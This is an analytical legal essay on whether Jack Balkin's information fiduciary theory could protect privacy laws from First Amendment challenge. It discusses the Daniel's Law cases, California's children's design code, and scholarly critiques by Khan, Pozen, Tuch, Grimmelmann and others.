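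The court's preference for customer consent does not automatically apply to a privacy law either. Requiring customers to opt in compels less speech when government mandates disclosure, but it restricts more speech than an opt-out rule when government limits disclosure. In US West, the 1999 case about telephone records, the appeals court faulted the government for requiring customers' approval in advance without showing that an opt-out would be inadequate. A state defending a law like Maine's would therefore need evidence that people do not use opt-outs or cannot understand them.

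The decision did not depend on whether DoorDash owed its customers a duty of trust. A law based on Balkin's duties would at least have had a better purpose than New York's, because it would have protected the people whose data was involved.

### Daniel's Law

Laws that protect public officials' addresses raise the question of what government may demand from companies that have no relationship with the people in their records. In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge found the home address of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, on the internet. He went there to kill her, and he shot her son Daniel dead and badly wounded her husband. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and certain others tell a company in writing to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. A company that continues after ten business days may owe at least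 $1,000 for each violation.

The company Atlas Data Privacy sends these notices for about 19,000 people and has sued dozens of businesses for allegedly ignoring them. The defendants argued that the law violates the First Amendment. The trial judge disagreed and read the law as making a company pay damages only if it was at least negligent. The defendants appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey.

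The New Jersey Attorney General (2025) urged the Third Circuit to apply less than strict scrutiny, arguing that laws protecting privacy at home have long coexisted with the First Amendment. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), the court's order of September 2 did not choose a level of scrutiny. The defendants had conceded that the law served compelling interests, but the judges worried that a company might have to pay without being at fault, and that companies would remove too much information to be safe. They suggested that this kind of strict liability might fail under any level of scrutiny, so they asked New Jersey's highest court what the law required.

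That court answered on August 12, 2026, that a plaintiff who seeks actual damages need not prove the defendant had any particular state of mind, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). In Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, First Amendment experts said the answer had probably doomed the statute. In September the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits while it considered the constitutional question. The case was still pending in late October.

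By then a similar law in West Virginia had failed in court. A federal trial judge there applied strict scrutiny in August 2025 because the law regulated truthful, noncommercial speech by its content, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025). The Fourth Circuit affirmed on October 27, 2026. Smalley's *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (2026) explains that officials in West Virginia could sue a company without first asking it to remove their details. New Jersey requires that request, which gives its law a better chance of being upheld.

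These cases test the narrow reading of Sorrell, but they don't directly test Balkin's theory, because a people-search site that copies a judge's address from a property record is Balkin's perfect stranger, outside any fiduciary relationship. Unlike Vermont, West Virginia was not trying to weaken one side's sales pitch, yet its law still faced strict scrutiny because it singled out addresses and phone numbers. Bhagwat predicted something close to this for privacy laws in general. If other courts agree, a legislature that wants to restrict disclosure will have more reason to base its law on a relationship, although no court has yet said that a relationship would lower the level of scrutiny.

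### Vague duties

A statute that imposes a duty of loyalty would also have to define loyalty. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void if people cannot tell what it forbids, and courts require more precision when a law affects speech. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 regulated online services that children are likely to use. It restricted uses of a child's data that were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being and allowed some other uses only if they served children's "best interests." NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the act. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in NetChoice v. Bonta that such terms were too vague.

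Balkin's tests for disloyalty, such as whether users would find a use of their data unexpected or abusive, are no more precise. A legislature that copied them into a statute would invite the same challenge.

Balkin could reply that trustees and lawyers have long had to serve their clients' best interests and nobody considers their duty void. But judges have spent generations deciding what that duty requires, and a trustee usually knows the person the trust is for. A social network has millions of young users whose interests differ. A feature that recommends strangers as friends may help one lonely teenager and endanger another, and the company must choose one design before it knows whom the feature will help and whom it will endanger.

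A legislature could reduce the risk by listing forbidden acts, such as selling a user's location to a lender or using health searches to set an insurance price. The Third Circuit noted that Daniel's Law at least has a clear and objective trigger, since a company can tell whether a record contains a listed person's address. A duty of confidentiality can be nearly as precise, but a duty of loyalty is harder to reduce to a list because Balkin wanted it to cover manipulation that nobody has invented yet.

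## What did scholars accept and what did they reject?

By early 2019 Balkin's proposal had wide support. Democratic senators had introduced a bill based on it, the Data Care Act, in December 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had sounded receptive. David Pozen of Columbia Law School described this success in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), a post on Balkin's own blog, but called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair." He had written a critique with Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. In the published article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen agreed with Balkin that the large platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention. But they doubted that fiduciary duties were the right response, or that these duties would fare any better in court than other privacy rules.

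### Would fiduciary status change the constitutional test?

Khan and Pozen called the constitutional benefit of Balkin's theory "probably chimerical" in *Symposium*, a summary they wrote for a law blog. Pozen gave the reasons in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog. He found Balkin's First Amendment claim the most intriguing part of the theory and accepted its premise that the Supreme Court has hinted at special rules for the speech of fiduciaries. His example was a law that limits what doctors may disclose about their patients. But he thought the Court had closed off the rest of the argument in NIFLA by denying that professional speech differs from other speech. He said that even the decisions most helpful to Balkin emphasize a close personal relationship between fiduciary and client, which Facebook does not have with its billions of users.

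NIFLA supports Pozen less than he suggests, because it did not change the doctor's duty of silence, which is his example. His point about closeness is harder to answer. Balkin can say that his reasons for imposing the duties do not require the parties to know each other personally. A large hospital must also keep patients' records confidential, though most of its staff will never meet those patients. But the hospital's duty grew out of the doctor's, and a judge would have to extend it further to cover a social network.

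In *Licensing Knowledge* (2019), Claudia Haupt of Northeastern University tried to explain what makes professional speech distinctive. She argued that First Amendment doctrine usually focuses on the speaker's interests and presumes that speakers are equals. Neither approach suits professional advice, because the client comes for knowledge that only the professional has. Both points help Balkin, since a Facebook user and the company are at least as unequal as a client and a professional.

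The rest of Haupt's account helps Balkin less. She regards a profession as a community whose shared knowledge determines whether advice is good. In an essay on NIFLA for the Yale Law Journal, she warned that professional speech can justify special rules only if courts define it narrowly, around the client's need for reliable advice. Social networks have no comparable body of knowledge, and no licensing board could judge whether a news feed met professional standards. The title of Haupt's direct reply to Khan and Pozen, *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), suggests a different comparison. A trustee's duties come from holding something valuable for another person, so they do not depend on giving expert advice.

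Chiles has since weakened Haupt's theory as a description of the law. Haupt would protect professional advice from a state that contradicts professional knowledge. Colorado's ban on conversion therapy agreed with the main medical associations, but the Court did not review it more leniently for that reason. *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken*, a 2026 column in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, faulted the Court for overlooking how often government regulates what professionals say to protect patients and clients. The column asked whether states may still require therapists to warn the potential victims of a dangerous patient, or require teachers and doctors to report certain facts to the authorities. Balkin's rules forbid disclosure rather than compel it, but they depend on the same state power to decide what a professional does with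 a confidence. If courts begin to examine reporting duties closely, they will find it harder to exempt duties of confidentiality from the same review.

### Why would an opponent of Lochner want this argument?

Khan and Pozen also questioned whether people who fear a new Lochner should want a fiduciary rationale at all. Pozen told Fitch that it was "not even a very appealing fantasy." Other theories of the First Amendment would permit much more regulation. Under some, commercial speech and computer algorithms deserve little protection. Under others, online services count as public utilities or public trustees, or the amendment allows or even requires government to improve the system of public communication. Pozen preferred these theories because they start from the companies' role as platforms for mass communication, whereas Balkin has to reason from precedents about doctors and lawyers.

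This objection has some force. An exception for fiduciaries leaves the general rule in place, so anyone who relies on the exception concedes that data laws outside it are suspect. That concession helps data brokers that have no relationship with the people whose data they hold. A lawyer who thinks selling a database is ordinary commerce, as Breyer did in Sorrell, has reason not to make it.

But Pozen admitted that the current Supreme Court may not like the alternatives either. Some of them also conflict with free speech more directly than Balkin's proposal does. Balkin argued in *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that social media companies have editorial rights over what they publish and that a law requiring them to be neutral is a "non-starter." A public utility rule that made a platform carry all lawful posts would override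 those rights, while a confidentiality rule would not.

Tamara Piety of the University of Tulsa agreed with most of Khan and Pozen's critique but was more sympathetic to Balkin's motive. They had pointed out that existing consumer protection law already forbids much of the conduct that worries him. Piety replied in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that the Court's growing hostility to the regulation of speech has weakened the foundations of that law. She read the fiduciary idea as an attempt to give consumer protection a new justification before the old one fails, but she did not expect it to succeed.

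### Is Facebook enough like a doctor?

Khan and Pozen spent most of their article on the analogy between platforms and professionals. They argued that doctors and lawyers exercise individual judgment for each client, while Facebook supplies access to a communications network. Doctors need sensitive facts to treat people, but a social network could carry messages and photographs without tracking its users across the internet. They called the data "the price Facebook has chosen to set." They also doubted that users had meaningfully consented, since surveys suggested that more than two-thirds did not know the company sorted them by interests and traits.

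These objections matter constitutionally because Balkin relies on the likeness to stop legislatures from making anyone a fiduciary just by calling them one. NIFLA shows how the Court might respond to a statute that did so. In a passage Haupt quotes, the Court objected that a state could reduce a group's free speech rights "by simply imposing a licensing requirement."

In *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, James Grimmelmann of Cornell defended part of the analogy. He compared what platforms do with data to what professionals do with confidences. Both need information to do their jobs, and fiduciary law makes sure they use it only for those jobs. He also pointed to trustees, who owe care and loyalty because someone has entrusted them with something valuable, and saw no great difficulty in extending their duties to people who hold information instead of money.

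Balkin's defense works best for the map app, which cannot give directions without a location. Need is a poor test of whether the duties apply to the tracking that Khan and Pozen had in mind. Under that test, a company would owe its users confidentiality for the facts it needed but nothing for the facts it collected needlessly, which rewards the worse behavior. It makes more sense to treat needless collection as a breach of the duty than as evidence that no duty exists. Users' ignorance undermines any claim that they agreed to Facebook's terms, but it is also one of Balkin's main reasons for thinking they need protection.

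The law of common carriers offers an older answer to the point about professional judgment. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, noted on his blog, Wetmachine, that the common law imposed special privacy obligations on common carriers before Congress wrote them into the Communications Act of 1934. Telephone and telegraph companies carried other people's messages, which is close to what Khan and Pozen say Facebook does, and they gave no expert advice. After Chiles, in which Gorsuch looked for specific historical traditions, the carriers' duties may be a better precedent for messaging services than a doctor's duties are. They fit less well where Facebook infers a user's traits from thousands of clicks, because the user never entrusted those conclusions to anyone.

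### Can a company be loyal to its users and its shareholders?

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders under corporate law, and shareholders' interests often conflict with users'. Pozen quoted a Delaware court as saying that directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end," within the limits of their legal discretion. If so, Facebook cannot put its users first as a lawyer puts a client first, and the analogy that supports the constitutional exception fails.

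Andrew Tuch, who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, answered in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the conflict does not exist because the duties would fall on different parties. The corporation would owe duties to its users, and its directors would still owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, which would include a fiduciary statute. Tuch quoted another Delaware decision, which held that a director cannot act loyally by causing the corporation to break laws it must obey. The qualification about legal discretion in Pozen's own quotation already points to this answer.

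Tuch thought financial firms were a better comparison than doctors. Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock are Delaware corporations with shareholders to satisfy, yet both owe fiduciary duties when they act as investment advisers. He argued that Khan and Pozen's reasoning would cast doubt on those duties too. He also rejected the claim that Facebook is too self-interested to be a fiduciary. In a shorter version for a law blog, he wrote that the drive to serve oneself at another's expense is often what creates the need for fiduciary protection.

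He left open whether the model would be effective or better than its rivals, and he did not set out to defend Balkin's reading of the First Amendment. His examples still give that reading some support, because they show that the law already treats large, impersonal, profit-seeking companies as fiduciaries, but they do not show that a court would relax its scrutiny of a law restricting what those companies may disclose.

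Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that his model was "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders. But according to a footnote in Khan and Pozen's article, which Tuch cites, he had told them in conversation that those duties would have to give way in important respects. By 2020 he was also more willing to say that companies' duties to users would disrupt business. Khan and Pozen had complained that he ruled out ending advertising based on users' behavior. He now wrote that the model would "transform existing business models." In the Knight essay he said that even modest duties would force companies to change, and he accused Facebook of having an inherent conflict of interest with its users and with democracy.

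Expanding the duties answers the complaint that Balkin's proposal is too weak, but it somewhat weakens his constitutional argument. He proposed lighter duties for online services partly so that they would survive a First Amendment challenge. The more the duties interfere with how a company makes money and what it shows people, the more likely a judge is to ask whether a narrower rule would have been enough. Balkin did not say how far the duties could expand before his First Amendment argument no longer protected them.

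In Balkin's 2020 bargain, platforms would accept fiduciary duties in return for immunity from liability for users' posts. This proposal depends less on whether platforms resemble doctors. It would also require platforms to work with rival applications that accept the duties, and to open their algorithms to government inspectors. Its weakness is that courts limit how far government may make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit, so a company could still argue that the conditions for immunity restrict its speech.

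### Can a court enforce loyalty without judging speech?

Piety raised a difficulty with the duty of loyalty more than with confidentiality. Balkin would forbid companies to manipulate their users, but Piety thinks nearly all advertising manipulates, since marketers test tactics on people and keep whatever makes them buy. To separate abusive advertisements from acceptable ones, a regulator would have to judge their content, and probably their truth, at a time when the Court demands ever stricter content neutrality.

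Grimmelmann reached a similar limit by starting from fiduciary law. A trustee can manage a trust well while avoiding deals that benefit the trustee personally, but a strict ban on conflicts of interest would forbid most online recommendations. Spotify has different licensing terms with different record companies, and every recommendation in a Facebook feed affects how long the user keeps scrolling. The best test he had found for search engines was honesty, meaning that a search engine does wrong when it returns results other than those it believes its users will find most relevant. He thought the fiduciary model failed completely for content moderation, because YouTube cannot be loyal both to the person who posts a video and to the viewer who wants it removed.

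Balkin had already excluded moderation on constitutional grounds. The two scholars drew the line in the same place for different reasons, which suggests that it is sensible. Recommendations remain the hard case because a court applying Grimmelmann's test would be deciding whether a company sincerely held the opinions expressed in its rankings. That is closer to policing speech than stopping the sale of a location record is.

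Neil Richards still chose loyalty as the main remedy. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), he and Woodrow Hartzog argued that existing privacy law fails to stop companies from exploiting the people who trust them. They wanted the duty to cover "online experiences" as well as data, since the same companies control much of what people see and click. This addresses more of the problem, but it brings the law closer to regulating the companies' own expression. The article also considers whether loyalty should mean obeying users or acting in their best interests. A duty to act in users' best interests would be open to challenge under the vagueness ruling on California's children's code.

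*Information Fiduciaries and Political Microtargeting* (Rhum, 2021) proposed a federal statute that would impose fiduciary duties on online services. Critics had said that Balkin never explained how such duties might work, and Kimberly Rhum, then a law student at Northwestern, answered them using Facebook's political advertisements as an example. She observed that scholars had focused mostly on foreign propagandists and fake news, while legitimate candidates also combined voter data with personalized messages to reach small groups. She argued that Facebook's duties to its users would reduce some of the harm to elections.

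Balkin's own writing on Cambridge Analytica conflicts with Rhum's approach, because he placed political advertising at the core of First Amendment protection even when it is targeted. Rhum's best defense is that a fiduciary rule restricts how Facebook uses a person's data and leaves the candidate free to say anything. Vermont defended its limits on drug sales representatives in much the same way and lost. A statute that singled out campaign advertisements would be content-based and burden speech that courts protect far more strongly than drug marketing. Rhum thought her approach could also cover targeted commercial advertising, and a single rule for both would be easier to defend.

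### Keeping the framework without the exception

Feld accepted Balkin's view that the First Amendment mainly protects speech addressed to the public. But in *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties*, he saw no constitutional advantage in having judges recognize a new fiduciary relationship. States regulate warranties and legal ethics by statute, and he found no sign that courts treat duties differently depending on whether a judge or a legislature created them. He also thought the fiduciary category was too narrow, because cars, thermostats, toys and data brokers all collect personal information without any special relationship of trust.

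The contrast between statutes and judge-made law is too sharp as a reading of Balkin, who wrote in the Knight essay that the duties could come from either, or from an agency. Feld's evidence that ordinary privacy rules can survive a First Amendment challenge is a stronger objection. The government lost US West for lack of evidence, but in 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a later rule requiring telephone companies to get customers' consent before sharing their data with third parties, because the government had gathered better evidence. If a legislature can win by collecting evidence, it may not need Balkin's exception. But Feld wrote in 2019, before the West Virginia ruling applied strict scrutiny to a law about home addresses.

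He still considered the fiduciary model the best available guide for drafting a statute, better than treating data as property or relying on notices that nobody reads. He also allowed that a law based on fiduciary principles, as he considered HIPAA to be, might appeal to conservative judges. Solove took a similar view of the idea's purpose. He complained on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen had read the idea "far too literally," when he had meant only to borrow and adapt concepts from fiduciary law.

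That reply works as a defense of the idea as policy, but Balkin cannot use it in court. A legislature may borrow from fiduciary law as loosely as it likes, but a company challenging the statute will argue that it isn't really a fiduciary, and the looser the borrowing, the easier that argument will be to make.

Legislatures have mostly not adopted the fiduciary model. *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, an article in the University of Colorado Law Review, describes the model as "popular—and divisive" in proposed bills, while the state privacy laws in force give consumers a list of rights and companies a list of obligations. Most of those laws make exceptions for targeted advertising. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, William Marks looks back after more than a decade and concludes that Balkin's proposal shaped academic debate but "never took hold in law." He attributes this to the nature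 of digital platforms, not to a mistake in fiduciary thinking. He turns instead to artificial intelligence, where Balkin and Ian Ayres have proposed fiduciary standards for systems that perform a fiduciary's functions. A system that advises one person about an illness or a lawsuit comes closer to the individual judgment that Khan and Pozen found missing at Facebook.
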